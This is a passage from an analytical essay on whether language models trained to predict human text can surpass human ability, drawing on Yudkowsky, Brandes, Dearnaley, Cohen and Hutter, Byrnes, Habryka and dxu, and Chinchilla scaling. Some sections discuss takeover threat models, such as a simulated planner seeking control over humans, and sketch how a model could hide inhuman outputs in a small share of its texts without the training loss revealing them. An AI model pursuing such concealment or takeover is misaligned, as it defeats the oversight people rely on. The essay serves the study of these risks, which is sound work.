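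Doomimir later gives a good reply. He says that if a search would find ways to kill you given unlimited computing power, it would be unwise to run it on a smaller computer and trust that it won't find them. That would be a reason to care about the limit even while models are far from it, but only if the network is running such a search, which Simplicia doubts. The hash example can't settle this, because it concerns only the loss function, and a network might lower its loss either by searching or by copying what people do.

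Simplicia accepts that the limit could matter eventually. She expects the obedient behaviour of current models to break down somewhere between them and "the superintelligence at the end of time", which she admits may not be far off. She wants to know when it will break down, and for what kinds of systems. She also asks whether anyone needs more powerful systems, when an army of cheap AIs with an IQ of 140 might be enough to change the world. Doomimir finds this scenario wildly implausible and says that, even if it happened, people would already have handed over control. On the narrower question of perfect prediction, though, I think Simplicia is right, because a decision about existing models has to start from what they can do.

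### Above human level and still far from the optimum

Christiano's reply shows that we can't infer a model's ability from the difficulty of its training task, but it doesn't limit how capable the model can be. A model can be very far from optimal and still be better than every person, as GPT-3 was at predicting the next token.

Ciphers show how much room there can be above human level. The most common version of AES, a standard cipher, scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer rounds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best known attacks at roughly 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. Someone who found a practical attack on seven rounds would have beaten every published attack but still be three rounds short of the full cipher.

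Fluri and colleagues also tested five recent AI models on 191 cryptographic schemes. The models broke 65% to 86% of the schemes with known practical attacks. They broke another 6 to 12 schemes at full strength for which the researchers had found no published practical attack. Two models independently found an apparently unreported attack that recovers the entire 128-bit key of a scheme called SpoC. Most people couldn't find such an attack, but the models still can't break the full versions of AES and other widely used ciphers.

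RSA is a similar case. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, made attacks on these older 1024-bit keys cheaper, while keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that social media claims that AI had broken RSA altogether were false. These results are weak evidence about base models, because the systems had further training and could write and run programs. But they show that a system can be very good at cryptography without achieving perfect play.

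In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a defender of Yudkowsky argued that Kulveit had focused too much on the minimum of the loss function. The commenter said the essay was about the function's slope around human level, where slightly better reasoning still lowers the loss on texts such as Brahe's journal. This is a better argument than the one from perfect prediction because it applies to imperfect models. Kulveit's point adds the condition that better reasoning must also reduce the loss more per unit of capacity than anything else the model could still learn.

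That condition becomes easier to meet as models grow, because a larger model has room for things that a smaller one had to leave out. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, doubling a model's size let it learn facts a little over twice as rare. The allocation rule gives no reason for capacity to run out at human level in particular.

The loss also counts every token equally, while people care about only a few of them. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gave the example of a sentence about Nairobi. Readers care about which country it is the capital of, but the model gets just as much credit for predicting "capital" after "the". The commenter argued that GPT-4 rivalled people on the things they care about, even though it learned them as a by-product of predicting everything else. If so, models can become very capable by human standards before they make most of the possible improvement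 in prediction.

Limited computation doesn't always make a predictor simpler than its source, either. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. They gave a model the table with some probabilities missing, followed by the sequence. The program that produced the sequence only had to use the table, but the model had to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols it had seen so far. The model learned to do this, and its loss reached the theoretical value for a predictor that uses the given probabilities and estimates the missing ones. Finzi and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that AI models trained on human data can't surpass human intelligence. The example is very small, and any statistician could make the same estimates, but it shows a limited network learning a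 method that its source never used.

The inference was much harder in a version with Rule 30, where the models had to predict a later row of cells with some of the starting row missing. They still reached the best possible loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of missing cells. A modest amount of extra computation was enough when few cells were missing, but with many missing the problem soon became as hopeless as predicting encrypted rock-paper-scissors. Most human text probably falls between these extremes, so neither the hashes nor the game is a good guide to how far a larger model would get.

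A sceptic in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said that describing GPTs at implausible levels of performance doesn't help us judge whether they would be dangerous at plausible ones, and that it was up to Yudkowsky to make the danger plausible. Someone replied that a system doesn't have to reverse hashes to be dangerous. I think both are right, because the hash example doesn't show where danger begins, and a model's failure to reverse hashes is no evidence that it is safe.

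Christiano expects AI to transform the world well before models approach the limit of prediction. He considers it an empirical question how much of their ability before that point comes from copying the steps of human reasoning. If most of it does, imitation might keep models close to human ability even though going further would lower their loss.

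## The view that imitation keeps a model near human ability

Someone who accepts that the log loss has no stopping point at human level can still expect models of human text to stay near that level. *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (Brandes, 2023) makes the mildest case for this. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means here an AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) Nadav Brandes grants that language models could in theory exceed human level, but he expects text prediction to push them past it much less strongly than reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks would.

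### Where prediction pulls a model back

Brandes uses board games as an example. A program that learns to predict the moves in human games ends up weaker than AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing to win against itself. Everything the imitator can do remains "anchored in human capabilities", whereas AlphaZero's training does not tie it to human level.

A chess example shows how imitation can hold a model near human ability. Suppose that in some position human players find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise play a natural-looking blunder. A model that predicts their moves reaches its lowest loss, 0.97 bits, by giving the best move a probability of 60%. If it became a better player and gave that move 90%, its loss would rise to 1.42 bits, and training would push the probability back down. Reinforcement learning that rewards wins would keep pushing it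 towards 100%.

Whether imitation keeps a model near human ability depends on the kind of text. When people write down their own decisions, a model that decides better than they do predicts them worse. But better reasoning still lowers the loss above human level when the text records something people didn't decide, such as the position of Mars. Brandes says that a language model has no reason to learn a fact that no human has ever known and that doesn't affect how humans think. In 1600 the elliptical orbit of Mars was such a fact, yet knowing it would have helped to predict Brahe's journal. The claim is safe only for facts that don't affect what humans write, so it rules out much less of what a model could learn.

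Brandes also thought software could reach human level by linking many outputs of a model about as capable as GPT-4 into long chains of written reasoning, so that most of the thinking happened in English that people could read. Brandes couldn't think of anything a person does in a single mental step that GPT-4 couldn't also do, which suggested that reaching human level might only take more steps. Brandes therefore advised building on existing models instead of training stronger ones, and above all advised against training models on tasks that reward planning and long-term consequences.

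Developers did both. A later review of the post found it valuable but somewhat wrong about whether language models would act as agents, because people deliberately built the software that makes them do so. Brandes's comparison between prediction and reinforcement learning may well be right, but it is a reason to expect modest abilities from pure text predictors, and developers now go beyond building those.

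### A superb simulation of ordinary people

Roger Dearnaley, another writer on AI alignment, argues that the people whose text a model learned from limit how intelligent its own writing can be. Dearnaley gives the example of a future model, "GPT-10", trained on a great deal of text written only by people with IQs below 80. It would predict their words with superhuman accuracy, but its own writing would be no smarter than theirs.

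*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (Dearnaley, 2023) makes the general argument in terms of simulated characters, meaning the speakers or authors whose text a model is producing at a given moment. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that it soon leaves humanity far behind.) The computation available in one forward pass limits how capable a character can be, but it sets no minimum. A huge network can therefore use its capacity to portray an average person better than any novelist or actor could. Adding capacity improves the portrayal without making the character more capable.

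The example separates a model's skill at predicting from the skill shown in what it writes, but it works less well for text about the outside world. Suppose some of the people with low IQs record each morning's temperature in their diaries. A model that continued the diaries well would be forecasting the weather, perhaps better than any of the diarists. Its users couldn't get the forecast by asking one of the characters for advice, but they could by giving the model a diary to continue, much as Nardo's chess engine gets moves from a model of Stockfish games.

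Dearnaley concedes that ordinary training text would make a model somewhat more capable than the people who wrote it. Groups of people produce Wikipedia articles and scientific papers slowly, with many rounds of editing and debate. A large enough model would learn to write such texts in one pass, which no person can do. Training text also includes a little writing by people with IQs up to about 160, and Dearnaley guesses that a model could extrapolate from it, probably to 180, maybe to 200 and perhaps to 220.

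Beyond that, extrapolation gets harder because greater intelligence brings new abilities as well as improving existing ones. We can easily predict that a smarter person will make fewer mistakes, work faster and know more words, but it is much harder to predict which problems only they could solve, how their new abilities will combine, and what they would achieve after growing up among equally clever teachers and colleagues. Dearnaley points to films about geniuses, whose writers have the characters make the same predictable mistakes every time.

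To go further, developers would need new text, and Dearnaley estimates how much computation it would take to generate. On the generous assumption that extrapolation reaches an IQ of 240, simulating such a character takes at least 2.4 times the computation of simulating someone with an IQ of 100. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, training text should grow in proportion to model size, so the next model also needs 2.4 times as much text. The characters must write all of it, which takes 2.4 × 2.4, or about 5.8, times the computation needed to simulate the writing of the original internet. This computation grows with the square of the IQ, so text at an IQ of 1,000 would take 100 times as much as simulating the original. Developers got the original internet's text almost free, because people had already written it. The estimate also leaves out the physical experiments that the simulated scientists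 would have to run.

The arithmetic treats IQ as a quantity, but an IQ score is a person's rank in a population, with 15 points to a standard deviation. On that scale, a score of 200 corresponds to about one person in 80 billion. Dearnaley recognizes this problem and partly defines the very high scores by the computation needed to simulate them, but that makes the factor of 2.4 an assumption about computation, not a measure of how much more a character could achieve. The problem doesn't affect the point that no amount of human text contains examples of how a much greater intelligence writes.

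Dearnaley soon added an exception. In mathematics, and perhaps in coding, a program can check quickly and with little compute whether an answer is correct. A model can then generate its own training text, keep what passes the check, and perhaps become far better than any human. Dearnaley doubted that this would extend to all of science, and thought the world might have mathematicians with an IQ of 1,000 long before it had comparable scientists. This large exception arises because a model trained on text that has been checked for correctness is no longer just imitating people.

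### Indistinguishability as a safe target

Cohen and Hutter write about extinction, but their argument also applies to intelligence. If training aims to make a model indistinguishable from people, displaying superhuman ability would set it apart from them just as surely as trying to take over the world would.

Cohen and Hutter apply this to an argument about fiction that they attribute to Gwern Branwen. In that argument, a model might come to treat the text so far as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue it as such stories usually go, with the AI taking control. They answer that a human author of this story doesn't know how to take over the world. The author can write that the character succeeds and outline the strategy, but can't supply a plan that would work. Someone who typed such a story into a computer connected to the internet would not take over the world,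 and neither would a good imitation of that person.

They also reply to an argument, which they attribute to Yudkowsky in 2023, that a model able to simulate people must contain something that works out how to achieve its ends, because people do this. According to the argument, that part of the model will discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, and will do so.

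Cohen and Hutter first answer that the argument switches between two kinds of reasoning. People plan fairly well and a bit lazily, while an ideal planner would use every resource it could reach. Predicting human text requires simulating human planning, and nobody has shown that simulating an ideal planner would help to predict anything that happens on Earth.

Their second answer is that a planning routine returns a plan but does not carry it out. The routine works from a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what those actions would bring about. Suppose it works out which keys somebody should press to get computers manufactured, by sending emails and paying from a bank account. Inside the model, the result is a set of values in a computer's memory, so no email is sent and no money is spent. The plan could take effect by itself only if the routine were planning which values to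 write into that memory, and such a plan would not help the model simulate a person at a keyboard.

This is a good answer to the argument as they state it, because we can know that a planner exists without knowing what it is working on. It is less reassuring once developers connect a model's output to real email and bank accounts, since the keystrokes then have real effects. Only the first answer then remains, that the plan would be one a person might have made, and this depends on how good the imitation is.

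### How good the imitation would have to be

Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced imitator to imitate people well. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a model's excess loss into a guarantee about its behaviour:

$$|P(A)-Q(A)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

Here P gives the probabilities of whole texts when people write them, Q gives the model's probabilities for the same texts, and A is any event, for example that the text contains a workable plan for seizing power. The divergence is measured in nats. If it is small enough, no such event can be much more likely when the model writes than when people do, however capable the model's internal computation is. An argument from indistinguishability needs this kind of assurance.

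But the divergence for a whole text is the sum of the expected excess losses on its tokens. If a model has an excess of 0.05 nats per token, about 2% of the average loss of 2.56 nats mentioned earlier, the excess over 1,000 tokens comes to 50 nats, and the bound is √25 = 5. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is already uninformative at 40 tokens, where it reaches 1. To guarantee that no event's probability differs by more than one percentage point over 1,000 tokens, the excess would have to be 0.0000002 nats per token, which is 250,000 times smaller. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a sharper bound for large divergences, but at 50 nats it still allows a difference of almost exactly 1.

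It is easy to construct a model that exploits this. Let it imitate people perfectly in 99% of its texts, and in the remaining 1% write something that no person ever would. Its probability for every human text is then 0.99 times what it should be. That costs 0.01 nats per text, or 0.00001 nats per token in a text of 1,000 tokens, and an excess of 0.05 nats per token could hide it 5,000 times over. Anyone who read a few hundred of the model's texts would notice. But the training program computes the log loss on human text and never reads what the model writes. (The second network in a generative adversarial network does read samples, so it could catch the strange ones.)

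A vacuous guarantee is not evidence that a model is dangerous. Most of a real model's excess loss probably comes from harmless errors, such as giving slightly wrong probabilities to names and phrases, rather than from inhuman plans, but the inequality does not distinguish between the two. It also applies only to text like the training text, and a model with access to someone's bank account may be in a situation that few people have written about.

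Imperfect prediction therefore weakens both the argument for superhuman predictors and the assurance that models will be human-like. Someone who answers Yudkowsky by saying that real models are far from the optimal loss can't then rely on a guarantee that holds only very close to it. The case for human-like behaviour has to rest on how networks generalise from human text. Cohen and Hutter argue partly in this way. Krueger worries that a model might confuse doing something as a person would with doing it optimally. They reply that a model which copied people in most situations and planned optimally in a few would be a "curiously cumbersome" account of the data.

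### Abilities that come from imitation

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI with brain-like learning safe, is far more pessimistic than Cohen and Hutter about AI in general but agrees that imitation makes language models fairly safe. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes asks why an AI produces an output that is part of a skilful plan. For a current language model, he says, 99% of the answer is that people would output the same thing in similar circumstances.

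Byrnes calls the mechanism a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour. When the next letter in the training text is "a", training changes the base model so that it will output "a" in that context, and the model does this without wanting anything. Nothing like this happens in a person. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns to expect certain sights and sounds, but these are not commands to their own muscles. If they copy the skateboarder, it is because they want to, which is more likely if they admire the skateboarder than if they despise them.

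Byrnes gives the same answer to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argues that Yudkowsky is picturing human prediction, in which a person expects something and then separately decides what to do about it. That picture suggests an actress behind the mask with her own plans. A base model has no separate decision step, because its prediction of the next token is also its output. This answer bears on whether the predictor has aims separate from its characters' aims. It doesn't address the claim that some text takes more than human ability to predict, since predicting Brahe's journal is no easier for a system without aims.

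Byrnes supports the 99% with an example that uses partly made-up numbers. A prompt asks for a difficult mathematical proof, and an untrained network would produce a correct one with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. The probability rises to 0.1% after training on text, 1% after reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Text prediction doubles the probability about 156 times and the later stages double it about 8 times, so prediction accounts for 95% of the doublings in this example. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly selects among patterns that the base model already has, and cites several studies of reinforcement learning that support this.

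However, doublings are a poor measure of where the difficulty lies. A model needs most of those 156 just to write grammatical mathematics, and one that wrote fluent but wrong proofs would already have them. Suppose that on a harder problem prediction raised the probability from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻¹², and reinforcement learning then raised it to 1%. Prediction would still account for 79% of the doublings, although nobody could have obtained the proof from the base model. Byrnes allows that the rule might stop holding if developers scale up reinforcement learning far enough. Two further caveats are that models don't always generalise as people would, and that a lot of training text, such as fiction and dumps of data, isn't a record of how people behave.

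### Whether an imitator can go on inventing

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) concludes from this account of where abilities come from that language models will never get far beyond what people have already written if they continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) It also argues that if someone changes the models so that they can, their abilities will have to come from choosing actions for their consequences, and they will lose what made them safe. Byrnes expects language models to keep relying mainly on imitation, and then expects a new kind of AI that isn't based on it.

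The argument rests on a comparison with human history. People today have much the same brains as people in Africa during the last ice ages. Since then, humans have invented language, science and industry without training data from outside. In a comment on the post, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world to live in and leaving them for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in such a box would develop new sciences, but Byrnes thinks it "fundamentally impossible" that today's models would.

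The models could try to keep what they discovered by writing it down and putting it in their prompts. Byrnes doubts that this would work, because models struggle with a large body of interrelated ideas when nothing like it is in their weights. For example, a model might be trained on text with no trace of linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and then given a linear algebra textbook in its prompt. Byrnes thinks the model could look up definitions and copy worked examples but would never become fluent, let alone extend the subject. A student would spend months on the same book, and that study would change the student's brain. Real models seem to understand linear algebra because their training text used it correctly many thousands of times.

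The other way would be to update the weights inside the box, which would require some way of selecting which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this selection has to depend on what works, because errors would build up over the centuries if the models kept whatever they rated as correct. As the updates continued, less of the original imitation would remain.

On this view, a model can't learn from human examples how to learn and then do it without changing its weights, partly because its serial depth is limited. A network with 100 layers can carry out about 100 steps in a row during one forward pass, however long its input is. Learning takes far more, since each adjustment starts from the result of the last. Byrnes gives the example of an imitator that watches a program learn the video game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. The imitator could learn to play as the program did at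 any stage it had seen. To improve further, it would have to reproduce in its forward passes what another learning algorithm does over millions of updates. Similarly, Byrnes says, a model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), but not the learning that happened in between.

Written notes remove the depth limit, because every token a model writes becomes input for the next forward pass. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a model can take up to a million steps in a row. The notes still hold little information. With a typical vocabulary, a token can carry at most 16 to 18 bits, so 10,000 tokens hold about 20 kilobytes, roughly a hundredth of what a small network with a million weights holds. Longer notes would close that gap. Byrnes thinks that written reasoning changes nothing essential, and the remaining objection is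 about whether a model with fixed weights can get a new way of thinking from notes of any length.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares current models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* wasn't sure this condition would prevent invention. Clever adults who could already write but forgot everything after an hour might still invent a great deal, slowly, by taking notes obsessively and finding better ways to take them. Nobody knows whether they would, but if they could, fixed weights alone wouldn't stop models from inventing things. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that models that keep learning by updating their weights may be closer than most people assume.

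The same commenter's more basic objection was that if models in the box invent nothing where humans would invent science, they are bad imitations of humans, so the failure comes from today's models and not from imitation itself. A perfect imitator of people would go far beyond its training text, because people do. Byrnes largely accepts this about ideal imitation but denies that anything like a current network could achieve it. That makes the limit a matter of architecture. It also means that "near human ability" is a much higher ceiling than it sounds, since a population of faithful imitations could repeat everything humanity has done, and do it faster.

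A 2026 mathematical result is also evidence against the claim that language models can't get far beyond human-created text. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros of the Riemann zeta function that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis. The function governs how prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American, in *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

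An improved bound on one problem is far less than the centuries of new science that Byrnes's box requires, and it comes from mathematics, the field that Dearnaley exempted. But to keep this position, Byrnes must now argue either that such results go only slightly beyond what people had written, which gets harder to defend with each new result, or that reinforcement learning has already changed where the models' abilities come from. The second reply would preserve the argument about imitation, but it would mean that the change Byrnes warned about had begun.

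## The questions on which the two sides divide

Neither side thinks that the prediction objective stops rewarding improvement at human level. One reviewer who expected language models to be a dead end still voted for the essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* because they thought its point was valid. Neither side thinks that today's models can reverse SHA-256. Both can also accept that models already predict the next word better than people do, which Oh and Linzen attribute largely to better memory.

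The two sides disagree on six questions, nearly all about what training does in practice. In the table below, a demonstrator is a person or program whose output a model learns to predict, and gradient descent repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to lower the loss.

| Question | What someone who expects superhuman predictors should observe | What someone who expects human-level predictors should observe |
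|---|---|---|
| How much loss is left to remove? | Loss keeps falling steadily as models and training text grow, well past the point where base models reason as well as people. A better reasoner could still predict much of what remains. | Further reductions become too expensive while base models still reason no better than people. What remains is mostly entropy, or text like hashes that no feasible model could predict. |
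| Does removing it take facts or reasoning? | Of two models that know the same facts, the one with the lower loss is better at new problems. Late gains come increasingly from passages that take several steps of inference. | Late gains come mainly from rare names, dates and turns of phrase. Lower loss improves quiz scores but barely helps with new problems. |
| Does gradient descent find general procedures? | Models solve problems longer than any in their training text, and problems where the usual associations point to the wrong answer. Larger models do this in more subjects. | Accuracy drops sharply on such problems, although the same rule would solve them. Larger models handle more familiar cases but still fail outside them. |
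| Can imitation exceed its demonstrators? | A model that has learned only from weak players or puzzled doctors beats the best of them. It solves some problems that none of them could. | The model roughly matches the best demonstrators, perhaps with fewer slips. Its improvement slows as it approaches them. |
| Does the predictor know more than its characters show? | Researchers find correct answers inside the network while it is writing a character who gets them wrong. Some are answers that no human author knew. | Some human-like character can express whatever the network knows. Prompting for the cleverest character brings out nearly all the ability there is. |
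| Does further training make the limit moot? | A little reinforcement learning takes a model well past people, because the ability was already there. | A little reinforcement learning only makes the model more reliable. Going well past people takes a great deal of it, and happens mainly where a program can check the answers. |

Few people agree with one side on every question. In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, for example, Dearnaley expects LLMs to be superhuman at prediction but the characters they simulate to be only somewhat cleverer than people.

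### Telling the answers apart

Loss can keep falling without making a model any cleverer. *Leon Lang's shortform* lists several ways scaling up could disappoint. First, the remaining loss might become harder to remove. To check for this, researchers can subtract a scaling law's fitted floor (the constant that its curve approaches) from the losses and plot the rest on logarithmic axes. The points lie on a straight line as long as every tenfold increase in scale removes the same share of the remainder, and the line flattens if that share shrinks. Second, the line might stay straight while performance on useful tasks stops improving, which would suggest that the model was learning facts or quirks of style rather than better reasoning. Third, performance might keep improving, but too slowly to be worth the money.

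A tiny reduction in loss can matter a great deal. An essay on the *scaling hypothesis*, the idea that larger networks become more capable more or less automatically, gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" has a loss of 1 bit on the pronoun. That is only about 0.014 bits per character over the 73-character sentence, yet any reader would notice the mistake. Calling someone dead ten sentences after calling them alive adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. The essay concludes that "the last bits are deepest", so a model would need real understanding to remove them. It also raises the opposite possibility, that a model might go on absorbing facts "without ever ascending to the higher planes of cognition", though its author thought GPT-3 had largely dispelled that doubt.

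*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) is closer to the view that imperfect text predictors can stay at or below human level, though its author warns that much of the paper is "vibes" from practical experience. A model trained on ordinary web pages learns forum styles, celebrity gossip and news long before any serious mathematics, because these are much more common. Better prediction of the web should still help with new mathematical problems, but only very slightly. Developers can change this by putting more mathematics into the training text, so the answer for one mixture of text may not hold for another.

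Whether training finds a general procedure depends partly on how much there is to memorise. The *scaling hypothesis* essay suggests that a network could store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. Memorising takes less space when there are only a few sums to predict, but there are 8.1 billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, so with enough variety the general method should become the more compact way to lower the loss. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* makes a similar argument about ideas that appear hundreds of times in different words. Someone who expects human-level models can reply that a few shortcuts may cover nearly all the sums people write down.

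*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a test that distinguishes between these expectations. In the training text, particular tokens tend to fill particular roles, and the test prompts reverse the assignments. A model that relies on these associations should fail, whereas one that has learned the rule should be unaffected.

The two sides disagree about whether a model trained to imitate people can outperform them. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes a challenge from Scott Alexander, who says he will admit he was wrong if AI forecasters don't far surpass the best human ones within a year or two. Forecasting is a good test because the people who wrote the training text didn't know the outcomes. But the models behind these forecasters have usually had reinforcement learning too, so their success might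 not be due to imitation alone.

Christiano suggested a test of how a model's knowledge relates to the characters it writes. The model first predicts the outcome of a news story directly, then predicts the words of a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the step-by-step forecast is better, the model gets a significant part of its ability by copying human steps of thought. If the direct forecast is better, the model has knowledge that the person it is writing doesn't express. Christiano thought each method would be better in some ways.

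### Habryka and dxu on whole tasks

*Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”* is a dialogue between the LessWrong users Habryka and dxu from when GPT-4 was a leading model. dxu asks whether a model trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before its writing matched that of people. Habryka expects it to develop "many vastly superhuman capabilities", such as knowing more facts and predicting the next token better than anyone alive. dxu agrees that GPT-4 already surpassed people on many such measures, but both are unsure whether a model could apply its skill at prediction to a long task.

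The discussion begins with a note in *dxu's shortform* about when a system needs goals. A few rules for choosing the next move are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. As tasks get longer, the possible paths multiply until it is simpler to specify the outcome and work out how to reach it than to write rules for each step. Habryka would once have expected models to need this well before they could do competition mathematics, and was surprised by how far they had got by choosing one token at a time.

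Habryka calls text predictors "1-token reasoners". Every prediction in training starts from the real text, so training doesn't reward a model for writing something that will help a thousand tokens later. People, by contrast, learn from how whole attempts turn out.

When a model works on a problem so long that the question will soon drop out of the text it can take in, restating the question from time to time would help. Human authors rarely do this, so a model that imitates them will rarely do it either. If only 1% of authors restate the question at a given point, a model that does so 90% of the time has a loss of 3.29 bits on that choice, compared with 0.08 for a model that matches the human rate. Training on prediction therefore discourages the habit. But if such a point comes up once in 2,000 tokens, the habit adds only 0.0016 bits per token to the loss. Habryka wouldn't be surprised if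 a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning were enough to teach it.

dxu doubts that models learn a kind of reasoning that works up to some length and then stops. AlphaZero trained on searches that covered 800 positions, but it plays better still when it can search further. Habryka would accept the comparison if language models had learned to reason over 2,048 tokens, but thinks they have learned to reason over one. This part of their disagreement is about whether gradient descent finds general procedures.

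dxu then asks whether Habryka's view implies that some tasks people can do will defeat every language model, however large. Habryka says no, because a large enough network could do anything a person can in a single forward pass. The prediction is instead that models without training on whole tasks won't become much more dangerous when they get more room to think.

The phrase "1-token reasoner" needs some qualification. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that later predictions draw on the computation a model did at earlier tokens, so training also makes that earlier computation more useful for later predictions. For example, after "The Eiffel Tower", a model already retrieves the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". Training still doesn't reward it for writing words that make later ones easier to predict. Habryka corrected the dialogue after a reader raised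 the point about earlier computation, but kept this narrower claim.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows mathematically that if some test can tell a model's longer passages from real ones, the model's next-token loss can still go down. Good enough next-token prediction therefore also produces realistic longer passages. But real passages seldom restate the question, so even a perfect match would leave out the reminders that Habryka has in mind.

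Their main uncertainty falls under the last two questions in the table. If the network has much stronger abilities than its characters show, a little further training might redirect those abilities to whole tasks. Habryka guessed that "a lot" of the machinery would transfer but had trouble explaining why. A model that could direct that machinery at a whole task would have thousands of forward passes instead of one. Models had come close to competition mathematics with very little training on outcomes, so Habryka feared that more such training would bring an "enormous capability spike".

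According to dxu, reinforcement learning on a task will almost certainly improve performance on it. If fine-tuning can make a base model dangerous, somebody will eventually do it, so dxu counts the base model as already having the dangerous capability. This is a sensible rule for judging risk, but it doesn't show how much training the change would take. A thousand pass-or-fail scores carry at most 1,000 bits of information, which is plenty to teach a model to restate the question but far too little to specify a new way of doing mathematics. A large improvement from so little training would mean that the model already had the ability, whereas training on millions of examples might have created it.

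Habryka also suggested training models to predict several tokens at once, each conditioned on the model's own previous output. A commenter objected that a model might then choose tokens just to make the next ones easy to predict. One OpenAI model rated 32 repetitions of the letter "a" over 100,000 times more probable after "Once upon a time, there was a" than an ordinary opening about a gifted girl. Habryka replied that the output would still be scored against the real text, so the repeated letters would count as wrong. The commenter thought a better measure would lead towards reinforcement learning, where output is scored by something other than its match to the next human word.

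Developers have since gone in that direction. When OpenAI's o1 made reinforcement learning on written reasoning prominent, dxu wrote that this "basically obviates" safety arguments based on imitation. For similar reasons, a reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question of a model trained only on human text "academic in 2024", though still good practice for harder questions. Someone replied to dxu that reinforcement learning that starts from human ways of thinking would probably produce a very different system from reinforcement learning alone.

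Another reply was that the answer depends on whether later training substantially changes the inside of the network or only "wraps around" what prediction built. If it only wraps around, developers should be able to freeze the inner weights before that training and lose little performance. If freezing them greatly reduces performance, the later training is changing how the network works, and a limit on imitation is much weaker evidence about the finished system.

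## How far trained models are from the lowest possible loss

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano assumes that real models are far from perfect prediction. The usual estimate of the distance seems to contradict this. Researchers train many models of different sizes, fit a smooth curve to their losses, and extend it to see where it levels off. By this measure, the largest models' losses are already close to the lowest possible loss.

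### The Chinchilla law

The best-known curve comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They described the results with the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A/Nᵃ is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss that comes from its limited training text. Both shrink as N and D grow. What remains is the fitted floor, E, which Hoffmann and colleagues expected to correspond to the entropy of natural text.

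Their estimates were E = 1.69 nats per token, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They wanted the formula to help them decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger network and more text. They also used two other methods, and all three favoured smaller networks and more text than was usual at the time. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula recommended about 40 billion parameters for the same computation, while the other two methods recommended sizes closer to Chinchilla's. Even so, the formula is now usually called the Chinchilla law.

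Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the fit for the research group Epoch AI. They recovered 240 of the runs from a published graph, reading off each model's size, computation and loss from the position and colour of its dot. The published constants fitted these points badly. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical run, and the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. The refit gives

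$$L(N,D)=1.82+\frac{482}{N^{0.348}}+\frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

### A worked example

Training a model with 10¹² parameters on 3 × 10¹³ tokens takes about 300 times as much computation as training Chinchilla did. The size term for this model is 482 divided by about 15,000, or 0.032. The data term is 2,085 divided by about 85,000, or 0.024. The predicted loss is therefore about 1.87 nats per token, only 0.06 above the floor.

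On these figures, the floor makes up 97% of the model's loss. Chinchilla's loss is 0.16 above the floor. Reducing the model's distance from the floor from 0.06 to 0.03 would take about seven times as many parameters and seven times as much text, which means nearly 50 times the computation. If the floor were the optimal loss, there would be very little left to gain from better prediction, and gaining it would take a lot of computation.

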